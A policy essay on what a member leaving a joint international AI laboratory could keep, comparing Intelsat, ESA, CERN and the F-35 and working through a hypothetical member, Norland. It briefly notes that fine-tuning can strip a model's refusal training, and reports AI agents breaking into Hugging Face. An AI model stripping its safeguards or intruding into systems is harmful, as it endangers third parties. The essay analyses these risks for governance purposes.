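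*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead that investors from many countries buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. A government could leave simply by selling its shares to any willing buyer. But shareholders normally have no right to a copy of the company's model, so members would not receive the weights, and there would be no need to decide whether they could keep them after leaving.

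### How members left Intelsat

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. They began with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. Members invested capital, earned a return on it, and paid for the capacity they used. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends the consortium as a model because AGI, like satellite communications, is likely to be mainly a commercial technology. The report leaves enforcement and the spread of dangerous technology to future work.

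Intelsat's founders did discuss exits. The agenda in *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) includes the questions of whether members should be free to withdraw, what counts as default, and whether suspension should be automatic. The rules they settled on are in the withdrawal article, available in a copy from the Japanese space agency JAXA titled *Article XVI*.

Each state in Intelsat joined the treaty and either invested the money itself or chose a telecommunications body to do so. The state and the investor could each leave on three months' notice. If only the investor left, the state could take its place or choose another, so the country could remain a member.

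A member leaving Intelsat lost its votes as soon as it gave notice, whereas a state leaving ESA keeps its vote until it goes. In exchange, the departing Intelsat member took on no new obligations, but it still owed its share of contracts already authorised and of liabilities from earlier acts. The Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice under this procedure on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to United Nations treaty records.

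An investor that was three months late with its capital contribution automatically lost its rights but kept its obligations. After three more months, the other investors could vote to treat it as having withdrawn. The member states could also remove a state that had broken the treaty, but they first had to consider its side of the case, a step CERN's convention does not require. The treaty also protected members from automatic exclusion if their status in the International Telecommunication Union, a separate body, changed. Britain had no such protection in Galileo when it left the EU.

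The operating agreement printed with the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) contains the rules on money. Intelsat's board had to send a departing member a proposed settlement within three months of its departure. The board took the original cost of everything Intelsat owned, subtracted depreciation and debts, and adjusted the result if Intelsat had paid investors too much or too little for the use of their capital. It multiplied this value by the member's investment share, which normally matched its share of satellite use. If Intelsat's property had a net value of $400 million, a member with a 5% share would receive $20 million.

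Intelsat could pay this over several years, with interest, as fast as it repaid the remaining members' capital. It also repaid the departing member's contributions to existing contracts, which therefore worked like a loan. A state that leaves ESA pays similar bills but gets no money back.

A country that left Intelsat gave up its votes and future profits but could still route telephone calls through the satellites. Countries outside the organisation could apply for capacity, and Intelsat charged all users the same rate for the same kind of use. Under the operating agreement, legal disputes between Intelsat and a former member went to arbitration. Neither CERN's convention nor ESA's clearly gives former members that option.

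Members were used to this kind of settlement because Intelsat recalculated investment shares every year. Those whose share had grown paid those whose share had shrunk, using the same valuation. Intelsat also had to offer a buy-out to investors from the interim period whose states did not join the permanent agreements. Forethought's draft treaty is interim too, and its members would negotiate a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then, the project would need a buy-out rule for any state that did not want to continue, even if none had left before.

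### How an AI model differs from a satellite

When Intelsat bought out a member, that member's share of the satellites passed to the others. But if a member of a joint AI laboratory held the model weights, it could take the payment and still keep a working copy.

An AI model also loses its lead much faster than a satellite network does. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, according to Forethought, while AI companies now release new leading models every few months. A valuation of the laboratory's best model could therefore be out of date within a month. A short lead makes a former member's copy less of a commercial threat, but the copy can stay dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear.

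A stolen or badly guarded model could help criminals anywhere, so the people at risk may live in countries that never joined the laboratory, whereas a dispute between two governments over a satellite usually harms only those two countries. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. A departing state would no longer have to follow the laboratory's security rules unless the treaty extended them, and non-members would have no part in negotiating its exit.

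Some members could also do serious damage by leaving. The United States could have launched a satellite system without its allies' technology, but AI developers depend on a few suppliers, including TSMC in Taiwan, which makes advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them. Forethought's draft includes the Netherlands as a founder for this reason and mentions withholding such equipment as a way to pressure Washington. The Netherlands could use the same threat after joining, which would put it in a position similar to Britain's in ELDO.

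### Norland gives notice

Norland, a hypothetical member, pays 10% of a joint laboratory's costs and hosts a quarter of its chips. After the laboratory has finished its second model and while it is training its third, Norland gives notice that it will leave.

Suppose that the laboratory has spent €30 billion, the lower end of what Petropoulos and colleagues estimate for the first three years of a CERN for AI. Data centres account for €25 billion of this and have lost half their value, which is plausible because AI chips last about four years. The laboratory has no debts, and training the second model cost it €2 billion. Norland has paid €3 billion in total. Its payment under a rule like Intelsat's depends heavily on how the laboratory values the second model:

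| Value given to the second model | Total value of the laboratory | Norland's 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, if training counts as a running cost | €12.5 billion | €1.25 billion |
| Its training cost, €2 billion | €14.5 billion | €1.45 billion |
| An estimated market price, €40 billion | €52.5 billion | €5.25 billion |

Intelsat's rule used recorded cost, so it would produce one of the first two figures. Norland could object that it had shared the risk of failure and should also share the gain. The others could reply that they have no €40 billion to divide unless they sell the model, and that paying market value would encourage members to leave just after a success. Recorded cost is more practical because accountants can check it, though it gives Norland more reason to want a copy of the weights instead of the money.

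The notice period determines whether Norland would still be a member when the laboratory finishes the third model. If training takes another six months, Norland would leave before it ends under Intelsat's three-month rule. Under the rule at CERN and ESA, Norland would remain a member for at least another year. It might have to pay for the training in either case, because the laboratory could have authorised the whole run before it received Norland's notice.

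Norland also has a bargaining advantage that Intelsat's investors lacked. The data centres on its territory have a book value of about €3.1 billion, assuming book value is proportional to the number of chips. This is more than twice what the laboratory would owe Norland if the valuation were based on recorded cost. If the two sides disagreed about the payment, Norland could refuse to release the machines, and the laboratory could refuse to pay until it did.

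Intelsat's rules offer a way to stop Norland from taking both the money and the model. A departing member kept its acquired rights only if Intelsat had not already compensated it for them. Under a similar clause, Norland could either accept payment for its share of the second model and give up its right to use it, or keep that right and receive money only for the chips and buildings. This would be fair to Norland and the other members, but it would not make Norland's copy safer for everyone else.

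## Model weights after a member leaves

A member leaving a joint AI laboratory could take a copy of every finished model, or have only hosted access to the models. A third party could instead hold a copy in *escrow* and release it on stated conditions, or the member could take money and no model. The founders have to choose before the laboratory hands anything over, because the laboratory can't take back a copy and most technical safeguards don't work on a copy that a member already holds.

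### Four rules applied to Norland

Suppose Norland, the hypothetical member that pays 10% of the costs, leaves when the laboratory has finished its second model and half-trained its third. By then, Norland has trained the second model further on its own medical and court records, and the laboratory has spent €1 billion on the third. The payments in the table are 10% of recorded training costs.

| Rule | Second model | Half-trained third model | Versions Norland adapted |
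| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | Keeps the weights | No copy, perhaps €100 million | Keeps the weights |
| Hosted access | Uses it through an account | No access | The laboratory runs them for Norland |
| Escrow | A third party holds a copy | No copy, perhaps €100 million | The third party holds them too |
| Payment | €200 million | €100 million | Keeps its own records and any separate add-on files |

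Letting a departing member keep a copy of the weights is the most generous rule, especially for small members. A tenth of a model isn't useful, so a member with a 1% share would get the same complete file as a member with 50%. The smaller member would have paid about €20 million towards a model that cost €2 billion to train. A government could join shortly before the laboratory finished a model and leave with a complete copy. Founders could prevent this by giving copies only to members that had paid for most of the training run.

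They would also have to define "finished". Training software saves the weights at regular intervals, so the half-trained third model already exists as a working file, though it is weaker than the final version would be. Developers usually do much of the safety training near the end, so the saved file may comply with requests that the finished model would refuse. That is a good reason to pay Norland for its share instead of handing the file over. But the laboratory could delay declaring the model finished until Norland had left. It would be safer to count the model as finished from the day any member first puts it to use.

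With hosted access, Norland would depend on the remaining members, much as users of Galileo's encrypted signal depend on the EU for keys. The treaty would have to fix the price, the capacity and the number of years, since developers like to retire old models and free the chips. The laboratory could also see what Norland's officials asked. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the advantages of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: users can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on them because no provider can change or withdraw them. Norland would want its own copy for the same reasons.

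Defence against cyberattacks is another reason. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive argued that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

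Escrow would give Norland some protection if the others cut off its account. Companies that buy software sometimes have a third party keep the source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. A neutral state could hold the second model in the same way and release it if the laboratory closed or ended hosted access without good cause. The laboratory would then gain little by threatening to cut Norland off. But someone would have to decide whether the conditions for release had been met, and if that took two years, Norland would be left with an old model.

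€200 million is very little for a model that cost €2 billion, so a laboratory that wanted departing members to take money instead of a copy of the weights would have to offer more than recorded cost.

The adapted versions need their own rule. If Norland changed all the weights, its version is a complete model that can do nearly everything the second model can, so letting Norland keep it would amount to giving it a copy. Developers can also store an adaptation as a small add-on file that works only with the original. Norland could take that file home safely, but would have to start again with another model to get much use out of its records. It would also have to trust the laboratory to delete the versions trained on its citizens' medical files.

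### What the laboratory can enforce

If Norland promised to delete its copy, inspectors could watch it wipe a disk but couldn't know whether it had kept another copy. They would also have trouble checking how it used the model. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, but running a copy for a few hundred officials, or removing its safeguards with some extra training, takes far less computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with large-scale AI development and use, and sets aside some rules that a state could break with little computing power.

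The laboratory could hand over a weaker copy of the model after trying to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges current techniques for this insufficient. It estimates that workable techniques are one to five years away, but warns that the problem may be intractable for advanced models. The removal might also have to survive further training, since Norland could try to teach the model the removed knowledge again.

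Encryption can stop a member from opening a stored copy alone if the key is divided among the members. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. When two members are required, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member holds one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require six members, the laboratory would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

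Forethought's plan would, "if technically feasible", require six of nine founders to agree before the weights could be unlocked. This requirement is mainly meant to stop the United States, which would host half the data centres, from taking over the project. If four founders left with their parts of the key, the remaining five couldn't open their own model. The laboratory would have to issue a new key before each exit, but any six of the old parts would still open old encrypted copies.

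Dividing the key protects a model only in storage. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy them. *Attested hardware* partly solves this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with that key. The laboratory checks the fingerprint and signature, and sends the decryption key only if the machine is running approved software, which uses the weights but never exports them. Norland could then run the model in its own data centre without being able to read the weights. If the decryption key had to be renewed every month, the laboratory could also switch the model off by declining to renew it.

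But Norland would have the machines in its own building, where these protections are weakest. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data passing between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass the check.

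Another approach prevents any member from ever holding the whole model. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) divide a model into consecutive pieces and run them on different participants' computers. A participant could still collect the pieces one by one, by leaving and rejoining under other names, so the system keeps changing the pieces in ways that cancel out. Suppose one piece multiplies by 2 and the next by 3, for a total of 6. The system changes them to 4 and 1.5, which still gives 6. Someone who saved the old 2 and later obtained the new 1.5 would get 3 instead of 6. The real system does the same with large random matrices.

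Changing the pieces 10,000 times barely affected the performance of two small models, with about half a billion and one billion weights. Changing them every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3%. An attacker who had collected every piece, but at different times, still needed at least 60% of the computing used to train from scratch to get a working model.

These results come from simulations on a single machine, and frontier models are far larger. The method also assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small share of the computers, but Norland hosts a quarter of the chips. If the laboratory kept ten copies of each of eight pieces and placed them at random, Norland would have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting all eight pieces. The laboratory could restrict Norland to two of the pieces, but Norland would then hold every copy of those two, so the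 other members couldn't run the model after Norland left unless they had kept spares.

Long and colleagues also acknowledge that their system could help people run harmful AI services, because nobody can inspect or disable the weights in it. This is a serious drawback for a laboratory that exists partly to make AI safe.

Even with only hosted access, a user can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. Researchers have copied translation models this way. The laboratory could look for suspiciously large numbers of questions, but it couldn't easily tell copying from heavy use by Norland's civil service.

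### Britain's atomic bomb and what scientists remember

Even if the laboratory withheld every file from Norland, the Norland engineers who had trained its models would take their knowledge home. The United States faced this problem with Britain after the Second World War. British scientists had joined the American bomb project under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and about two dozen worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue the cooperation after the war. Congress didn't know about their agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and the act stopped the government from sharing atomic weapons secrets with other countries, including Britain.

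Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain exploded a plutonium bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The exclusion had not stopped Britain from building a bomb, but it made the work slower and more expensive, partly because British scientists knew much less about producing plutonium than about designing bombs.

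The exclusion also came too late to keep the British team's knowledge secret. Klaus Fuchs, one of its members, had passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. His confession in 1950 made the US government even more reluctant to work with Britain.

Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, and in July 1958 it signed an agreement with the United States to resume sharing nuclear weapons information. Congress had just changed the law to allow such exchanges with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, so Britain regained access partly because it had shown it could develop these weapons without American information.

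Norland's engineers would remember which training methods worked and which expensive ones failed. A secrecy agreement might stop them from publishing this, but it would be hard to enforce once they were working for their own government. They would still need chips, as Penney needed plutonium. Norland might also do worse than Britain, whose physicists had worked on a bomb before they joined the Americans. Britain took six years to catch up with a 1945 design, and an AI model reproduced after six years would be badly out of date.

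### How fast a copy loses its value

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, each for less than 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. Some took the lead by margins too small to be statistically meaningful, so the true leads were probably somewhat longer.

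In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, or six months on a stricter test. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a single consumer graphics card were at most a year behind.

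If the second model was as good as any in the world on the day the laboratory finished it, these figures give a rough idea of what Norland's copy would be worth later:

| Age of the copy | Points behind the best model | What others can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 weeks | 2 | Quite possibly a better closed model |
| 4 to 6 months | 5 to 7 | A similar model, free to download |
| 1 year | 14 | A similar model that runs on a home computer |
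| 2 years | 28 | Much better free models |

Free models may take longer to catch up than this. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Norland's copy would then be better than any free model for four months to a year.

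Norland might spend that whole period waiting to leave. If it gave notice three months after the laboratory finished the second model, it would leave with a six-month-old copy under Intelsat's three-month rule. Under the rule at CERN and ESA, the copy would be at least 15 months old, but by then the laboratory would probably have finished the third model too, and Norland could claim a copy of that.

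An old copy of the model might be worth more to Norland than to anyone else, because its ministries would have built their software around it. Free alternatives may not suit a government, since many of the leading open-weight models of 2026, including GLM-5.2, come from Chinese companies, and some governments avoid these for sensitive work.

Epoch's figures also come from a competitive market. If the laboratory had a worldwide monopoly on frontier training, as the MAGIC plan proposes, nobody would release a free model that matched Norland's copy, so that copy could remain among the most capable models for years. A laboratory with a monopoly therefore has much more reason to withhold copies than one with competitors.

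### Why an old model can stay dangerous

Britain's 1952 bomb was out of date within a month, when the United States tested a hydrogen device, but it could still have destroyed a city.

Outdated AI models can already do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open-weight GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Yet it used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to develop working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim.

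AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, likewise found that model significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. AISI regards the gap as time in which defenders can use better models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities. This works reasonably well for software that people update, but much less well for biological weapons, because a new vaccine can take months or years.

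A copy can also become more dangerous with age, because chips get cheaper, programmers write better tools for the model, and its owner has more time to remove the safeguards. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Norland's copy adds little danger once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, so there is a good case for keeping it in escrow until then. To tell when that point has come, independent testers would have to check for particular dangerous abilities, because a fixed delay or an overall score would be unreliable. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

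### Should acquired rights cover weights?

ESA lets a departing member keep the rights it has acquired, and Norland would want the same for the second model. It paid for a tenth of the training and shared the risk that the model would turn out badly. If it could only pay to use released models, as non-members would under Forethought's plan, its €3 billion would have bought it no better access than a country that never contributed would get.

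A right to a copy of the weights on leaving would also make governments more willing to join. Without it, a government that remembers what happened to Britain in Galileo might keep its own AI project running in case it lost access, or insist on receiving copies while it was still a member. The right would also give a government less reason to copy the weights secretly before giving notice. Some governments would also feel safer if several countries held powerful models, because no single country could then control them all.

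But every copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and Norland might sell or give its copy to a rival of the remaining members. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A leaked copy of a new frontier model could save a rival about that much time. The countries with the strongest AI companies would have the most to lose, and they might refuse to join a laboratory that gave its models to every member that left.

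For a recent model, the safety objection is stronger than the fairness argument, because people outside the laboratory would bear much of the risk and Norland can get most of the benefit in other ways. ESA's inventions rarely endanger third countries, and a member that leaves keeps mainly a licence. The laboratory could guarantee Norland hosted access to the second model, with a copy in escrow in case the other members broke their promise. Norland would still be worse off than a country leaving ESA, because that country already has the drawings at home.

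### Expulsion for a security breach

ESA applies the same terms to a member that is expelled as to one that resigns. That is hard to defend for a country that passed the laboratory's weights to someone else. Giving it another copy would make no sense, and even hosted access would let it keep learning from the model. But the laboratory could take away only what it still controlled, such as the country's account, the escrow copy and any money not yet paid out. If the country already had the weights, it would in practice keep them, whatever the treaty said.

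Forfeiture also gives the other members a reason to make accusations. If they could save €1.45 billion by finding Norland guilty of a breach, Norland would rightly distrust their verdict, particularly if the evidence came from their intelligence services. They could remove most of this temptation by taking away a guilty member's account and its claim to a copy while still paying its financial settlement, minus any damage that independent arbitrators had found. The laboratory could suspend access until the arbitrators decided.

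A member that resigns after a breach should face the same forfeiture as one that is expelled. Otherwise a government that expected expulsion would give notice first and keep everything. A laboratory could prevent this by making the breach itself trigger forfeiture.

Hackers might also steal the weights from Norland. If Norland faced the same penalty for this as for selling them, it would have a strong reason to hide the theft just when the other members needed to know about it.

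## Computing capacity after a member leaves

Turkey spent more than $1 billion on the F-35 fighter and made hundreds of its parts, but the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 and kept the jets it had built for Turkey. A member of a joint AI laboratory could lose its computing capacity in a similar way. Even if Norland copied a model's weights before it left, it couldn't copy the data centre. How much computing capacity it kept would depend on where the machines are and who supplies their software and spare parts.

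### Turkey and the F-35

Nine countries developed the F-35 together and share its production. Turkey first invested $125 million, and its total investment passed $1 billion after 2002 (Taylor 2019, *The F-35 Dispute and Tensions in the U.S.-Turkey Relationship*). The partners' 2006 memorandum of understanding on production made Turkey an equal member. Seven Turkish companies made more than 800 components, and Turkey planned to buy 100 aircraft.

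In 2017 Turkey also agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for about $2.5 billion. American officials feared that an S-400 operating near F-35s would gather radar data on how to detect them, and that Russia would get the data. Turkey thought the two sides could manage this risk, but the United States rejected its proposals for further technical study. Turkey took delivery in July 2019, and within days the United States announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. Turkish pilots and maintenance staff training in America had until the end of the month to leave.

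The memorandum had rules for voluntary withdrawal and for ending the agreement by mutual consent, but none for expelling a partner. As Taylor explained two months before Turkey's removal, the United States is the first owner of every F-35 built, and the memorandum let each country apply its own export law. Washington could therefore refuse to hand over Turkey's jets without breaking the agreement. In April 2021, Washington terminated the memorandum, and the other partners signed a new one without Turkey, according to Duvar English's *US officially notifies Turkey of removal from F-35 program*. The legal basis for the termination is unclear, but any partner could withdraw on 90 days' notice, so the other eight could have left together and started again. Leaving expulsion out of a treaty gives a member little protection if the others can withdraw and sign a new one without it.

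According to *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey's F-35 Jet Transfer* (Manuel, 2026), six of Turkey's jets, which its pilots had trained on, were still in American storage in October 2026. The US Air Force's $861.7 million order for 14 aircraft also included six originally meant for Turkey, Janes reports. These six are probably different aircraft, since the Air Force expected some of the order to arrive as late as May 2026.

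The Pentagon said that moving Turkey's share of production elsewhere would cost $500 million to $600 million and that Turkey would lose $9 billion of future work, according to Breaking Defense (2019). The $9 billion is revenue, out of which Turkish firms would have paid for wages and materials, but Turkey still had far more to lose than its partners. Turkish factories were hard to replace quickly because they made large parts such as the centre fuselage. Some of their contracts ran until the end of 2020, Janes reports, so they kept supplying the programme after Turkey could no longer buy its aircraft.

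### Leaving the F-35 programme voluntarily

A partner that left by choice had a much easier exit. The withdrawal clause, quoted in *Canada Would Face No Penalties for Withdrawal from JSF Program* (2010), required 90 days' notice. The departing partner had to pay any costs of changing or cancelling contracts that its departure caused, but its total payments could not exceed its agreed share of the programme.

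Canadian officials disagreed about what this would mean for Canada. Alan Williams, who had signed an early version of the agreement, said Canada's only penalty for leaving would be for cancelling contracts for its own aircraft. An official whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca thought Canada would have to negotiate a payment towards its partners' development costs, and that this payment would "not be insignificant". Canada had paid $168 million of a promised $551 million by October 2010, so under the cap it could have owed at most another $383 million.

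Dan Ross of the Canadian defence department told the Standing Committee on National Defence (*Evidence*, 2010) that if Canada withdrew from the F-35 programme, its existing parts contracts would run out and no new ones would follow. Canada could still have bought F-35s from the American government as an ordinary customer, but Ross put the extra fees at $850 million to $900 million, or about $13 million to $14 million for each of the 65 aircraft it wanted. Turkey, by contrast, could not buy the aircraft while it kept the S-400.

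### Turkey's attempt to return

Turkey is asking for F-35 aircraft rather than its money back. The Levant Files' *Turkey Ready to Relinquish S-400 Ownership in Bid to Rejoin F-35 Programme* (2026) reports that its defence minister, Yaşar Güler, asked at the Pentagon on 30 November 2026 to rejoin the programme and receive 100 jets on the original terms. He also said Turkey was ready to give up ownership of the S-400 system. The next day President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the system and would get the F-35s.

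Despite his promise, an American law of December 2019 bars the Pentagon from transferring F-35s, their parts or their technical data to Turkey, according to enikos.gr's *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35*. The defence and foreign secretaries can waive the ban only after certifying to Congress that Turkey has met certain conditions. The main ones, according to JINSA's *Still a Flight Risk* (2026), are that Turkey no longer possesses the S-400 and pledges not to acquire a replacement. JINSA, an advocacy group, opposes a sale even if Turkey meets the conditions, because of Turkey's hostility to Israel. Meeting them would remove a legal obstacle but would not entitle Turkey to the aircraft.

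Turkey hoped to settle the dispute by the end of 2026. UNN's *Turkey is ready to get rid of Russian S-400s* reports that the separate American sanctions cannot be lifted without Congress, and that a new Congress under Democratic control takes office on 3 January 2027. On 3 December, Turkish officials said only that talks would continue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*.

Turkey had paid for development, trained its pilots and made parts for every partner's jets, but the United States still held the finished jets. Even if some had already been in Turkey, the ban on parts and technical data would have made them hard to keep flying. A country that pays for hardware can still lose the use of it if another government controls delivery and maintenance.

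### What Norland could claim

When Norland leaves, it could try to keep the quarter of the laboratory's chips that it hosts, use machine time it has paid for in other countries, or seek payment for its 10% share of the data centres.

Norland is in a strong position to keep the chips on its soil, but its legal claim to them is weak. It controls the building, the electricity supply and the police outside, but the laboratory owns the machines and the other members paid for most of them. Norland paid for a tenth of all the laboratory's chips, which doesn't make it the owner of the quarter in its territory.

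If Norland has prepaid for machine time abroad, its position is closer to Turkey's. It might have a clear contract for 10% of the laboratory's capacity until December, but an operator in another country could still close its account in minutes. Arbitrators could order compensation a year later, but Norland's ministries would have had to find other computers by then. Norland would be safer with some prepaid capacity at home, or with a right to move its work to a commercial data centre at the laboratory's expense.

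A share in the value of the data centres is a claim to money, so nobody has to give Norland access to anything. This claim overlaps with the claim to machine time. When Norland uses a tenth of the chips for another year, it uses up a tenth of the value the chips lose in that year. If the laboratory also paid Norland for that value, the other members would be compensating Norland twice.

### When the departing member is the host

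A state that leaves ESA must compensate the agency for property lost on that state's territory, unless the two agree that ESA may keep using the site. In Norland's case, this rule would protect the other members fairly well against losing the machines but poorly against losing time.

If chips are scarce, replacing the capacity in Norland could cost much more than its book value of about €3.1 billion. A rule based on book value would then let Norland seize the machines and pay less than any other buyer. The treaty could prevent this by requiring Norland to pay the higher of book value and replacement cost.

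Suppose Norland seizes a quarter of the laboratory's chips while the laboratory is training its third model, which needs another six months on the full set. If the laboratory keeps complete saved copies outside Norland, it would lose only the work since it last saved the weights, and it could continue on the remaining chips. The rest of the training would take eight months instead of six, if speed is proportional to the number of chips. The model could lose its lead during the two-month delay. ESA's rule covers lost property, and the laboratory would have trouble arguing that a late model counts as lost property.

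How the laboratory divides the training between countries also affects what Norland gets. Each site could train a complete copy of the model and regularly combine its results with the others'. The run could then continue fairly easily after losing any site, but Norland would have a complete copy of the half-trained model in its building. If each site instead held only some pieces of the model, Norland would get an incomplete one, but Norland could stop the whole run until the other sites had loaded the missing pieces from a saved copy.

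An agreement on continued use would avoid most of this. The laboratory could keep running the Norland site for the two years the machines have left, pay for electricity and remove the chips at the end. Norland would promise to let engineers and spare parts in, and to protect the machines from seizure by its courts and ministries. Britain's two EGNOS ground stations show that former members can make such arrangements work.

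The laboratory could offer Norland machine time in other countries for as long as Norland kept its promise. But Norland would have a quarter of the laboratory's chips in its territory and be entitled to use only a tenth of the total capacity, so it could more than double its capacity by seizing the chips. The laboratory could make seizure less tempting by withholding Norland's refund until the agreement ended. Because the refund is worth less than the machines, the laboratory would also need other security, such as a deposit in a neutral country.

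### Norland's account

In this example, the data centres cost €25 billion, are two years into a four-year life and lose value evenly. Electricity, staff and repairs cost €1 billion a year. The laboratory has also ordered €8 billion of new chips, which it has not yet paid for and will receive after Norland leaves. Under an ESA-style rule, Norland owes 10% of the chip bill. The table leaves out any payment for models and uses book value for the indemnity.

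| Item (€ million) | Cash on leaving | A year of machine time, then cash | Norland keeps the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the data centres' value | +1,250 | +625 | +1,250 |
| Running costs for the year | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Indemnity for machines in Norland | 0 | 0 | −3,125 |
| Share of unpaid orders | −800 | −800 | −800 |
| Balance | +450 | −275 | −2,675 |

Norland would receive €450 million if it left at once and the laboratory kept using its site. If Norland instead kept its old allocation for a year after leaving, an arrangement called *run-off*, it would owe €275 million. It would have used 10% of the machines for that year, and their value would have fallen by another quarter of their original cost. If Norland had already paid that year's running costs, it would owe €175 million.

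A one-year notice period has the same effect on the refund as a year of run-off. Each month reduces Norland's refund by about €52 million, in return for a month's use of the machines. A member that stopped using its allocation after giving notice would still lose the money, so it should be able to sell the unused time to other members.

The bill for new orders depends heavily on which older programme's rules the founders copy. Under ESA's rules, Norland would pay the full €800 million and get no share in the new machines. Under Intelsat's, it would pay the same amount and be repaid later. Under the F-35 clause, the laboratory could cancel a tenth of the order and charge Norland only the cancellation costs. If those came to 20%, Norland would owe €160 million instead of €800 million, and its balance after leaving with cash would be €1.09 billion instead of €450 million. The other members would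 get 10% fewer new chips but would not have to pay Norland's part of the bill.

The F-35 rule seems fairest for machines that a departing member will never use, provided the supplier accepts cancellations. If the supplier doesn't, Norland should pay its share and receive a matching part of the machines' value later, as at Intelsat. ESA's rule makes more sense for a satellite, which is useless until finished, than for a data centre, which the members can make 10% smaller.

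The rate of depreciation matters almost as much. After two years, Norland's share would be worth about €830 million if the machines lasted three years instead of four, and about €1.67 billion if they lasted six. Norland would argue for a long life if it wanted cash, and for a short one if it wanted to keep the machines, because it would then have to buy out the other members. The founders should fix the rate before anyone knows who will leave. They could also use separate rates for chips and buildings, since a building and its grid connection can serve several generations of chips.

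### Export licences

These calculations assume that the laboratory can deliver what it promises. Most advanced AI chips use American designs, and the United States can require a licence to export them or move them between foreign countries. The laboratory might therefore need American permission to send Norland the chips it had bought, or to take its own chips out of Norland.

Export rules for AI chips can change faster than a treaty's notice period. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have let 18 allies import advanced AI chips almost freely and limited imports by most other countries. Poland and several other EU members were not among the 18. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it was withdrawing the rule. If the rule had taken effect, members of a joint European laboratory would have had different rights to buy the same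 chips.

A promise in the laboratory's treaty might not prevent the ban, even if the United States had signed it. The F-35 memorandum expressly made an exception for national law. A stronger treaty could omit that exception, but in American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. The United States would still be breaking its promise under international law, and Norland could claim compensation, but an American company would have to obey the ban.

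The supplier also faces a risk. Taylor warned that harsh treatment of Turkey could make allies less willing to join American-led projects and make purely European ones look more necessary. This gives Washington a reason to use such powers sparingly. The United States still removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because American officials thought keeping it in would put the whole fleet at risk.

### Updates and controls built into chips

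Norland could keep using its existing chips for some time without the supplier's help. If one chip in twenty failed each year and none could be replaced, about 90% would still work after two years. Losing software updates would probably cause problems sooner. Known security holes would go unfixed, and new AI models might not run well on old software. Norland could prepare by storing spare parts and complete copies of the software, although a licence might forbid it to use them after it left.

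Controls built into chips could make the cut-off much faster. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. One method times a signal, as satellite navigation does. A trusted computer sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer measures the delay. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several trusted computers in different places can narrow down the location.

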